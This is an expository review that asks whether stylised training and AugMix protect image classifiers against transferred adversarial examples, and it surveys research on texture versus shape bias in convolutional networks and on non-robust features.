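# Stylised training and AugMix as defences against transferred adversarial examples

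## Transferred adversarial examples and the case for removing texture cues

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, though the change is slight enough that a person still sees the same object. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to mislead one network also misleads another that the attacker cannot inspect. Keeping a classifier's internals secret therefore does not make it safe. Stylised training and AugMix are two defences that alter the training images in the hope that the network will depend less on surface texture. Both are based on the idea that adversarial changes work mainly by disturbing texture.

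Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a large output wherever the patch beneath it resembles a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a fine speckle. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. ImageNet, the collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs used in most of the experiments discussed here, has 1,000 classes.

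Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss the correct labels. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1% gives about 6.9. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the training program uses it to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same method to change the pixels while holding the weights fixed.

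### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could get the label "fire truck" by pasting in a fire truck. The standard limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Transfer tests usually set ε to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 6% of the range. The attack may change all 150,528 values in the image by up to that amount.

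Suppose the attacker holds a network *f*, the surrogate model, and wants image *x* to come out as some chosen class *t*. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, a paper on attacks of this type, write the task as an optimisation problem, which in the notation used here is:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon$$

In words: among all images that differ from the original by no more than ε at any value, find the one on which the surrogate's loss towards class *t* is smallest. Nobody can search all those images, so the attacker starts at the original and takes many small steps. Stripped to its core, one step is

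$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), t))\big)$$

where α is the step size (2 in *S4ST*), the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, and Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Here is the tenth step for three invented pixel values, with ε = 16.

| Original value | Allowed range | After nine steps | Gradient of the loss | Moved by 2 against the gradient | After the pull back |
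| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 104 to 136 | 126 | +0.0040 | 124 | 124 |
| 64 | 48 to 80 | 50 | +0.0001 | 48 | 48 |
| 200 | 184 to 216 | 216 | −0.0300 | 218 | 216 |

The first gradient is forty times the second, but both values move by exactly 2. The change to each value is capped separately and the total is not capped, so moving one value the full distance doesn't limit how far the others can move. The third value has already reached its cap, so the step doesn't change it.

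These small changes matter because there are so many of them. If the gradient entries average 0.00001 in size, a step of 2 on all 150,528 values lowers the loss by about 3, to a first approximation, which multiplies the probability of the chosen class by about 20. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process, commonly for 300 steps in a targeted attack and 900 in *S4ST*. Practical versions also average the gradient over past steps, smooth it, and randomly resize or otherwise transform the image before each gradient calculation. These additions help the altered image work on networks other than the surrogate.

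### Why the attacker needs transfer

Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has them and almost always succeeds. The owner of a commercial classifier does not release its weights. An attacker who can query the classifier may be able to find a perturbation by trial and error, but this requires access and leaves a record of the queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, without querying the network they want to fool (the attacked model), and then sends the finished image to that network.

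It is not hard for an attacker to get a surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attackers and defenders, describes attackers training their own network on the same dataset as the attacked model, or on another dataset drawn from the same distribution. It reports that from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two networks, the data and other factors.

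An early test against a real service came from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They submitted altered images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling company, knowing neither its network nor its training data, and its labels did not even match those of ImageNet. Of 100 images made on a single surrogate, 57 came back with labels that had nothing to do with the picture. For 100 images made on four surrogates together the figure was 76. (The researchers judged relevance by eye.)

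*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how far transfer can fall short of white-box success. It ran the plain iterated attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ε = 16 and the aim of causing any error. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which is not convolutional, 7.5% of the time. The plain attack is weak by current standards. The method with the best average in the benchmark, also starting from ResNet-50 alone, fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and the vision transformer 90.6% of the time.

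### Targeted and untargeted success

Those percentages are untargeted success rates, meaning the share of adversarial examples that the attacked model assigns to any wrong class. The targeted success rate is the share it assigns to the class the attacker chose. If the attacker aims for "sea lion" and the model predicts "toaster", the image counts as an untargeted success and a targeted failure. The two rates can differ greatly for the same attack, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which rate it uses.

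Liu and colleagues measured both untargeted and targeted transfer in 2016, using 100 ImageNet photographs and five convolutional networks. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples were always classified as the chosen class by the network they were made on, but by a different network only 0 to 4% of the time. The root-mean-square change to the images was about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than ε = 16 permits, so the low targeted transfer was not due to a small budget. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) report a similar result at the usual budget in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. A standard iterated attack on ResNet-50 produced the chosen class 93.7% of the time on ResNet-50 and 1.4% of the time on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

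The 2016 study offers a geometric explanation for the large gap between untargeted and targeted transfer. It started from a photograph of an anemone fish and moved away from it in two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction at right angles to it, recording each network's label at each point on the resulting plane. Every network labelled a patch around the original photograph correctly, and the edges of these patches lined up well across networks. Farther out, the labels differed, even among three ResNets that varied only in depth. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the original class's region, which ends in roughly the same place for every network, whereas a targeted attack has to land inside one particular other region, whose location differs between networks. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plane, so most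 target classes had no region there to land in.

In the same study, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, so the best direction for fooling one network is far from the best direction for fooling another. Untargeted attacks can still transfer because they need only a direction that leaves the shared region within the budget, and many directions do.

Optimisation makes the targeted case worse. In *S4ST*, Liu and colleagues describe how a plain attack quickly drives the surrogate's confidence in the chosen class towards 100%. The gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, leaving an image overfitted to that network. Naseer and colleagues attribute the problem to earlier attacks' reliance on class boundaries, which change from one model to the next.

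Targeted transfer is still possible. In the 2016 experiments, crafting the image against four networks at once raised the targeted success rate on a fifth to between 11% and 46%, though the perturbations were somewhat larger. *S4ST* reaches an average of 83.0% with a single surrogate and no training data, mostly by randomly rescaling the image during the attack.

### The argument for removing texture cues

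The usual protection against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this makes training take roughly ten times as long and substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images. A method that only altered the training images, with no attack inside the training loop, would be attractive even if it gave only part of the protection.

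The case that stylised training or AugMix could do this runs as follows.

1. Ordinary convolutional networks rely on texture to classify images.
2. Transferable perturbations work by altering texture cues.
3. Stylised training or AugMix reduces a network's reliance on those cues.
4. A network that relies on them less is fooled less by perturbations made on an ordinary network.

If all four hold, adversarial examples made on an ordinary surrogate should fool a network trained in one of these ways less often than they fool an ordinary network.

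Premise 1 contradicts the older, still common view that successive layers of a network assemble edges into wheels and windows, and these into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that local texture matters more to these networks than overall shape. By texture they mean an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur, elephant skin or a wall of identical bottles. Their best-known image has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and a standard ResNet-50 labels it an elephant.

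*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) states that reliance on texture is "perhaps the main reason" convolutional networks are susceptible to adversarial examples. Part of the argument is that far more pixels belong to textured surfaces than to object boundaries, so an attacker who may change every pixel a little can alter much more texture than outline. Borji also ran an edge detector over attacked images and found that the edge map stayed almost intact at small perturbations. (The paper's defences supply edge maps to the network and do not use stylised training.) However, a network's reliance on texture does not establish that this reliance makes it susceptible. The network could depend on texture for its everyday decisions and still have a different weakness that attackers exploit.

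Premise 3 covers two different procedures. Stylised training repaints the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and keeps the labels, while AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to make consistent predictions across them. Premise 4 applies the argument to transfer. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, so the perturbation consists of whatever changes move the surrogate's output. If those are changes of texture, they should have less effect on a network that relies less on texture. The argument does not cover an attacker whose surrogate had the same stylised training.

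Versions of this reasoning have been around for years. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture, and supplied both labels. They reported a gain of 14.4 percentage points on ImageNet against a one-step gradient attack. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) still cited mixed evidence, including observed links between shape bias and adversarial robustness, but also a study in which training on edge maps increased shape bias without improving robustness.

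Both training methods were designed for purposes other than defending against adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues created stylised training to reduce texture bias, and tested the resulting networks on noise, altered contrast, blur and similar distortions. They explained that noise, rain or snow easily spoils a texture but leaves the object's shape fairly stable. Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix for corruptions and data shifts unforeseen at training time, and their paper names adversarial training as the popular remedy for adversarial examples. Neither set of tests involved an opponent who searches for the most damaging change.

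Attack papers later used these networks as test cases for defence. Naseer and colleagues generated perturbations on ordinary ResNets and tested them on ResNet-50s trained in different ways: one with AugMix, one on stylised images only (the SIN model), one on both stylised and ordinary images (the SIN-IN model), and several with adversarial training.

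## Whether convolutional networks classify by texture

The usual evidence that ordinary convolutional networks rely on texture comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested networks on many images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Other groups have since reproduced the result, but they disagree about how much it reveals about how networks classify ordinary photographs, partly because they define "texture" and "rely" differently.

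### Texture, local shape and global shape

Global shape is the outline of a whole object and the arrangement of its main parts. Local shape is the form of one part, such as the curve of an ear or the rim of an eye. Texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, usually because a pattern repeats across it.

The line between shape and texture is unclear. Each of a leopard's spots is a ring of dark blotches with its own contour, which makes it a local shape, but hundreds of these rings repeat across the flank, which makes them a texture. Which description is better depends partly on how far away the camera was. Suppose a program cuts a 224-pixel photograph into a 6 by 6 grid of tiles, each about 37 pixels wide, and shuffles them. If the leopard is distant and each ring is 10 pixels wide, most rings stay intact, so the shuffling destroys the animal's shape but keeps its texture.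 If the leopard is close and each ring is 60 pixels wide, every ring is cut. The animal's edge is also ambiguous. The line around the body is a global shape, but up close it is a fringe of hairs with the regular roughness of a texture. Blurring the photograph removes the fringe and keeps the outline.

Software needs an exact definition, and the common choice is the Gram matrix, which de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, write for one layer of a network as

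$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$$

where $F_{im}$ is the output of filter *i* at position *m*. If two filters both give the outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, their entry in the matrix is 2. If the second filter gives 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the entry is 0. The matrix therefore records how strongly filters respond in the same places, but not where those places are.

Gram matrices match the human idea of texture only partly. De Paolis and colleagues took 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "woven", and computed Gram matrices for them with 12 convolutional networks. A clustering program sorted the matrices into 47 groups. The best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human labels, out of a possible 5.5.

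### The cue-conflict test

For their main experiment, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program then merged one object with one texture by adjusting the pixels step by step until the network's filter outputs resembled those for the object and its Gram matrices resembled those for the texture. The researchers made five images for each pairing of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the calculation because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict.

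The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the researchers map onto the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Shape bias is then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give figures for a ResNet-50 that matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Out of 1,200 images, that is about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers, so the shape bias is 140 / 721, or about 19%. The other 479 answers matched neither cue and do not enter the formula. (The term is older than this test. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*,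 used it for a preference for shape over colour, which they measured with photographic negatives.)

Ten people took the same test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. People chose the shape category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figures for the networks were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

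Geirhos and colleagues had first tried removing texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But a network trained on photographs has never seen a line drawing, so it may fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the texture is missing. The researchers chose style transfer because its output looks more like a natural image.

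In a control experiment, a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a similar texture bias, so the effect isn't peculiar to ImageNet. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers instead created the conflict between shape and texture by cutting an object's silhouette out of a sheet of texture. When they told people to ignore the shapes and name the texture, people still mostly named the shape.

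The researchers took that last control as a sign of how strongly people default to shape. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%, so they may not have been able to recognise many of the textures. Networks have an advantage here because the style-transfer program builds the texture from the features of an ImageNet-trained network. The contrast between 95.9% and 22.1% therefore probably exaggerates the difference between human and machine vision, although the evidence that the networks are biased towards texture still stands.

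Results from BagNets also gave a reason to expect a preference for texture. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that can combine evidence from small patches but cannot use their arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches therefore carry enough information for much of the task. An ordinary network could learn to use them, but the BagNet result does not establish that it does.

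### How training changes the preference

Hermann and colleagues asked whether the preference for texture comes from the convolutional design or from the training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, sometimes with the shape as the correct answer and sometimes with the texture. One set had large letters built from small copies of another letter, so the shape and texture tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do so. The convolutional design therefore does not prevent a network from learning shape.

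Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, mattered most. The standard recipe crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. A small crop of a dog often contains fur but no outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The researchers then kept random crops and added other changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes above it.

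| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
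| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network classifies by shape more often than by texture, although it was trained without stylised images. This gain in shape bias came with a drop of 5.5 percentage points in clean accuracy.

The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one that learned from class labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, reached 37.0%. But ordinary training on labels with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage seems to come from its augmentations.

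Changing the architecture mostly had little effect on shape bias. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the main operation in transformers, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. AlexNet scored higher than ResNet-50 under the same objective, so architecture has some effect, but no design tested produced a majority of shape answers by itself.

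A linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer's outputs from a frozen AlexNet with ordinary ImageNet training identified the shape in a conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks still carried plenty of information about shape at that depth, but their final layers mostly did not use it when the cues disagreed.

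### Preference is not dependence

A conflict image shows which cue decides a network's answer when two cues disagree. In photographs of cats the cues usually agree, and a network can prefer one cue without needing it. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class and picks the larger total. A cat's shape adds 3 points to "cat" and its fur adds 4. Elephant skin adds 4 points to "elephant", which always gets 2 points from other features. The network labels a cat shape with elephant skin "elephant", by 6 points to 3, but it still labels a cat shape without fur "cat", by 3 points to 2.

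| Image | "Cat" | "Elephant" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cat | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 | Cat |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Elephant |
| Cat with its texture removed | 3 | 2 | Cat |
| Cat with its shape removed | 4 | 2 | Cat |

The network always classifies conflict images like this one by texture, so its shape bias is zero, even though it would recognise the cat in every one of them if the texture were removed.

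Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, based their challenge on this distinction. They also made three criticisms of the original experiment with conflict images. The "texture" of a chair category contains pieces of chair, with their contours and colours. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue occupies more of the picture than the shape cue. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

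They instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, choosing mainly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and networks retained.

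| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

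The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and nearly three quarters when the small tiles were moved. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training with stronger augmentation reduced that dependence considerably without changing the architecture, which agrees with the Hermann group's findings on preference between shape and texture.

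The small tiles are the most informative part of the experiment. Each is about 37 pixels wide, which is wider than the largest patches a BagNet can use, and shuffling leaves the inside of each tile unchanged. A network that used only texture at that scale should therefore have lost little accuracy. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet, so the researchers tested unshuffled photographs with the same grid lines drawn over them. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while shuffling cut it to 7%.

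The 16 broad categories may understate how much networks need texture, because a network can tell a truck from a bird without using fine surface detail. When the researchers repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes. Among the exceptions, zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

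This result contradicts the original view less than the paper's title suggests. Geirhos and colleagues had contrasted texture with *global* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3 by 3 shuffle destroyed the global arrangement. Both groups describe a network that relies largely on local evidence. They disagree about whether that evidence is surface patterns or parts, and the leopard's spots could count as either.

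### Doubts about both tests

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict images and found many of them hard to read. They asked 22 people to name both categories in each image. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time, and they often disagreed about the texture. In some images one cue obscures the other, as when elephant skin hides the outline of a keyboard.

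They also object that the formula ignores how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that names them in 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at texture and no better at shape, which matters for any defence that cites a higher shape bias as proof of success. Another objection is that the test distorts the score by restricting answers to its own categories. Averaged over ordinary convolutional networks, this restriction gave 20% shape answers and 30% texture answers. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. In this case, the restriction made the networks look less inclined towards texture than they were.

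Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with 6,000 pictures that each contain only one cue, either shape or texture. For ten classes with a distinctive form, such as hourglass, they drew the object's contours in white on black. For ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and cheetah, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class in the network's full list of guesses, so second place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.563 on shape and 0.568 on texture. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches averaged 0.05 on shape and 0.72 on texture, as expected if the pictures isolate the intended cues.

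By this measure, ResNet-50 can use either cue about equally well. But this result depends on the choice of classes, because the shape score comes from hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries. With less distinctive classes, the differences between training methods mostly lost statistical significance. Because the test presents one cue at a time, it also cannot show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted. It supports the claim that ordinary networks can use shape, but does not refute the finding that texture usually overrides it.

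The suppression test has problems too. Kim and colleagues applied it to networks deliberately trained to favour shape, and it did not detect the expected shift towards shape. More basically, nobody knows whether the filter and the shuffle are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter at nearly the same settings left 52% of an image's texture score, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of its shape score. The two scores have different units, but the figures give no reason to think the comparison was fair.

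Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, turned this into the best reply now open to the original view. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements that involve no neural network. They then compute *J*, which is the spread between the averages of the 16 categories divided by the spread of images within them. A high *J* means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an alteration is

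$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If *J* falls from 0.50 to 0.40, for instance, the damage is 0.2. The researchers blurred the images to suppress texture and warped them smoothly to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared accuracy wherever the two alterations did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under warping, so by this comparison they depended more on texture than on shape.

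This reverses the ranking of Burgert's group, but it is not conclusive. In a check by Jiang and colleagues, blur reduced one measure of texture to 30% of its original value, but it also reduced one measure of shape to 57%, so part of the loss may come from blurred local contours. A smooth warp bends an object's parts without separating them, and may spare much of the local shape that the 6 by 6 shuffle destroyed. Equal damage to hand-designed measurements also need not mean equal damage to the features a network has learned.

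### What premise 1 can still claim

Premise 1 is well supported if it means that convolutional networks favour texture over shape when the two conflict. Ordinary ImageNet-trained networks then classify by texture more often, though training can weaken or reverse this. The claim that they depend on texture to recognise ordinary photographs has much weaker support. They lose accuracy when fine detail is removed, but the evidence conflicts on whether they need it more than local shape, and the answer depends on how each is suppressed. The strongest version of the premise, that they recognise texture and little else, is false for ResNet-50.

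The argument for the defence may need only a preference for texture, because an attacker can add another class's texture instead of removing the cat's fur. In the invented network above, removing the fur never changes the answer for an ordinary cat, but adding more than 5 points' worth of elephant skin does. Such an attack works only if the network responds to a perturbation within the budget as it would to another class's texture, and neither conflict images nor suppression tests can show that it does.

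## Whether adversarial perturbations work through texture cues

Premise 2 is that transferable perturbations work by altering texture cues. For the defence, this has to mean that they change the features the network uses to recognise texture. The evidence cited for the premise often shows only that the perturbation looks like a texture to a person, or that it consists of fine, rapidly varying detail (high spatial frequencies).

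A perturbation can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. One that looks like faint speckle to a person may include the curve of a beak, at a contrast too low for the person to notice but high enough for a network to respond to. Borji observed that an edge detector gives almost the same output before and after a small perturbation, but this doesn't rule out such faint shapes. An edge detector usually keeps only the stronger edges, and a network may also use the weak ones.

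### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), the most influential account of why adversarial examples transfer, argues that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, but it does not mention texture. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in the animals' ears and muzzles, and also in ways that no person notices. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns the unnoticed patterns too. An attacker can then change those patterns without visibly changing the picture.

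The definitions are simplest for two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

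Here Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" means that the feature is evaluated under the one that hurts it most. A non-robust feature passes the usefulness test but fails the robustness test. Suppose two features both average 0.6 in favour of the correct label, and the attacker can shift one by 0.1 and the other by 0.9 on every image. Their worst-case averages are 0.5 and −0.3, so under attack the second feature favours the wrong class on average.

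Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by building a training set in which almost nothing else helped predict the labels. They started with an ordinary ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new class, perturbed the image until the ResNet-50 predicted that class, and stored it with the new label. A person might see an ordinary cat labelled "deer", for example. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

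The perturbations were small, with a cap on their total size instead of on the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the cap allowed a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers chose the new class at random in one version of the experiment and always used the next class in the list in another, so that the new class for every cat was "deer". They repeated both versions on a restricted ImageNet of nine broad animal groups.

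| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in it, so always answering "dog" could score above half if the test set has the same proportions.)

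The next-class version is more convincing, although its accuracy is lower. With random labels, a perturbation might add a trace of something visible from the new class that the network could learn from. Under the next-class rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call anything cat-shaped a "deer" and get every cat in the test wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of deer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the next-class rule.

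### How shared features explain transfer

Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar patterns. If a surrogate and an attacked model both rely on the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses the feature for the surrogate also reverses it for the attacked model.

Ilyas and colleagues checked a consequence of this by training networks of five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the expected result if learning from the perturbations and being fooled by them both depend on sharing the ResNet-50's features.

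Conversely, a new network seems to learn nothing useful about the classes from perturbations that do not transfer. Preetum Nakkiran devised an attack designed to fool one network without changing the predictions of others. When Crawford and colleagues used this attack to build relabelled training sets, networks trained on them scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the next-class rule, about the same as guessing.

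Nakkiran's attack also proves that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had left open. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common these examples are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average prediction for each image before and after the attack. They then divided the change by the usual difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the altered image as they would to a different object, and a score near 0 means that their predictions barely change.

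For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at ε = 3, but only 0.2% did at ε = 8. The score defines shared features by their effect on other networks, so it cannot by itself explain why an attack transfers. However, a separate check supports the distinction. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made not to transfer. If ImageNet behaves like CIFAR-10, the usual ε = 16 is more than large enough to change shared features.

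Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% clean accuracy, and 21.9% accuracy under a white-box attack that reduced a network trained on the original images to zero. Editing the training images can therefore provide some protection without an attack in the training loop, though the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to make the edited images.

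The protection was also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built their own version and attacked it at ε = 8, where its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on it changed features that its copies shared. Ordinary training had apparently found new non-robust features in images designed to exclude them, and the same could happen with images with randomised textures.

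### Why "easily changed" does not mean "texture"

The definition of a non-robust feature uses the label and the perturbation budget, but not whether a pattern repeats, how large it is or where on the object it lies.

Some textures are harder to change than some shapes. A zebra's stripes may differ by 150 levels of brightness, and an attacker with ε = 16 can reduce that difference by at most 32, which leaves the stripes obvious. But if a pale ear is only 10 levels brighter than the wall behind it, the same attacker can erase its contour or make the ear darker than the wall. A network that relied on the ear would be using a non-robust feature, even though the ear is part of the animal's shape.

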